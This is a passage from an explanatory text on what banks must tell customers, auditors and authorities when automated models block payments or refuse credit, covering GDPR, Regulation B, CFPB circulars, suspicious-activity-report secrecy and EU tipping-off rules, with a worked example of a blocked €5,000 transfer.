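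This is a sensible compromise for fraud models, because a judge can look at a threshold without publishing it. Banks will probably argue less that explanations reveal trade secrets than that they help criminals. The GDPR lets EU countries restrict people's access to their personal data to prevent and investigate crime, but the restriction must be set out in law and be proportionate. A bank's own policy of never explaining fraud decisions wouldn't meet those requirements.

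### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders that refuse credit to give applicants specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out general statements such as "you did not reach the required score". The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

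There is no general exception for suspected fraud. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's income statement looks forged, it must still give the applicant a notice. The regulation's sample form includes "unable to verify income", which the bank can use if that is the real reason. The bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can usually give an accurate reason without describing its fraud checks in detail.

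The commentary suggests ways to choose the reasons when a scoring system made the decision. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed. For example, if an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence and 5 for the device used to apply, where more points are better, the lender can compare each score with the average for that factor.

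| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Device | 5 | 8 | 14 |

The main reason is length of residence, with a shortfall of 10 points, if the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the device, with a shortfall of 9, if the comparison is with those who just passed. The commentary allows both methods, so the regulator has openly accepted that there can be more than one correct answer. Choosing a background for Shapley values presents the same difficulty.

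Attention weights would be a poor basis for these notices, because the lender could end up naming a factor that had helped the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, addressed algorithms in two circulars. In May 2022, it stated that a lender can't use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy the lender must be able to validate. In September 2023, it told lenders not to pick the closest reason on the sample form if that reason doesn't reflect what actually happened.

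The circulars may carry little weight now. They were never binding, and in May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents. But lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

The duty also rarely applies to a blocked payment. A transfer from a current account usually involves no credit, and Regulation B generally excludes a refusal to authorise a credit card purchase at the point of sale, unless the bank is in effect closing the account or changing its terms. So a US bank that declines a card in a shop usually owes the customer no reasons under this law, but it does owe them if it then closes the credit card account because it suspects fraud.

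### Secret reports

US banks must file a suspicious activity report on many transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime. Federal law forbids the bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in the transaction about the report, and regulations also forbid disclosing any information that would reveal that a report exists. The ban does not cover the underlying facts, so the bank may tell a customer that it stopped a $6,000 transfer from a new device, but not that it reported the transfer.

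Under the EU's anti-money-laundering directive, a bank may not "tip off" a customer by disclosing that it has sent or will send a report, or that it is analysing, or may analyse, possible money laundering. An explanation such as "our system found that your account resembles those of money mules" could therefore break the law even if the bank never files a report.

These rules protect investigations but don't impose a general duty to hide how fraud detection works. Banks have their own reasons to hide it, and EU payments law recognises some of them. For example, a bank that blocks a card need not say why if doing so would compromise security. If a counterfactual explanation reveals that a €450 transfer would have gone through, a fraudster can try that amount next time.

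A bank can also reveal that it has reported a payment by giving no reasons for blocking it. If it explains every other blocked payment in detail, customers who receive no reasons could guess why. It would be safer to use the same short, truthful wording for all blocked payments, reported or not, wherever possible, and to have a trained employee handle further questions.

### One blocked payment

Suppose the three-event history belongs to a customer of a European bank. Someone logs in, changes the phone number on the account and orders a transfer of €5,000. The model gives the history a score of 0.41, and the bank's software blocks the transfer without involving an analyst.

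When a bank refuses a transfer, EU payments law requires it to tell the customer and, if possible, to give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake, unless another law forbids it. If the reason was a recent change of phone number, the bank can say so. But it doesn't yet know who made the change, so a message sent to the new number may reach a fraudster. It should use the old number or another contact it already trusts.

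If the real customer made the change, they can confirm it and repeat the transfer. If the refusal affected them significantly, for instance because they missed the deadline for a house deposit, they can also request the fuller explanation under the GDPR. The bank would describe the data it used and how the change of details affected the decision, but it could try to keep the exact threshold confidential. If it relied on trade secrecy and the customer objected, the data protection authority or a court would decide.

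The bank's auditor can see much more, including the stored history, the attention weights, the threshold and the wording the customer received. The auditor should rescore the history without the change of details to check whether the reason given was true.

The bank must report certain suspected crimes to the national financial intelligence unit, the authority that collects such reports. The unit needs the facts, such as when the phone number changed, which device made the change and where the money was going. The bank can add that its model raised the alert.

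| Information | Customer | Auditor | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank blocked the transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The change of phone number led to the block | Usually, through a trusted contact | Yes, with the test result | Yes, as a fact about the account |
| Attention weights | Not normally useful | Yes | To a supervisor or data protection authority if relevant |
| Exact score and threshold | Usually not, unless an authority or court orders it | Yes | To a supervisor or data protection authority if relevant |
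| The bank filed a report | No | Only if the audit covers reporting, and then under the same secrecy | Yes, to the financial intelligence unit and others the law allows |

The "No" in the last row applies even if the customer is the victim. If the bank instead investigates the account and finds that the customer has been passing on money for strangers, it can still truthfully say that the change of phone number led to the block, as long as that doesn't hint at the investigation. It can't mention its suspicion of money laundering, and national law may also limit what the customer can obtain through a GDPR request.
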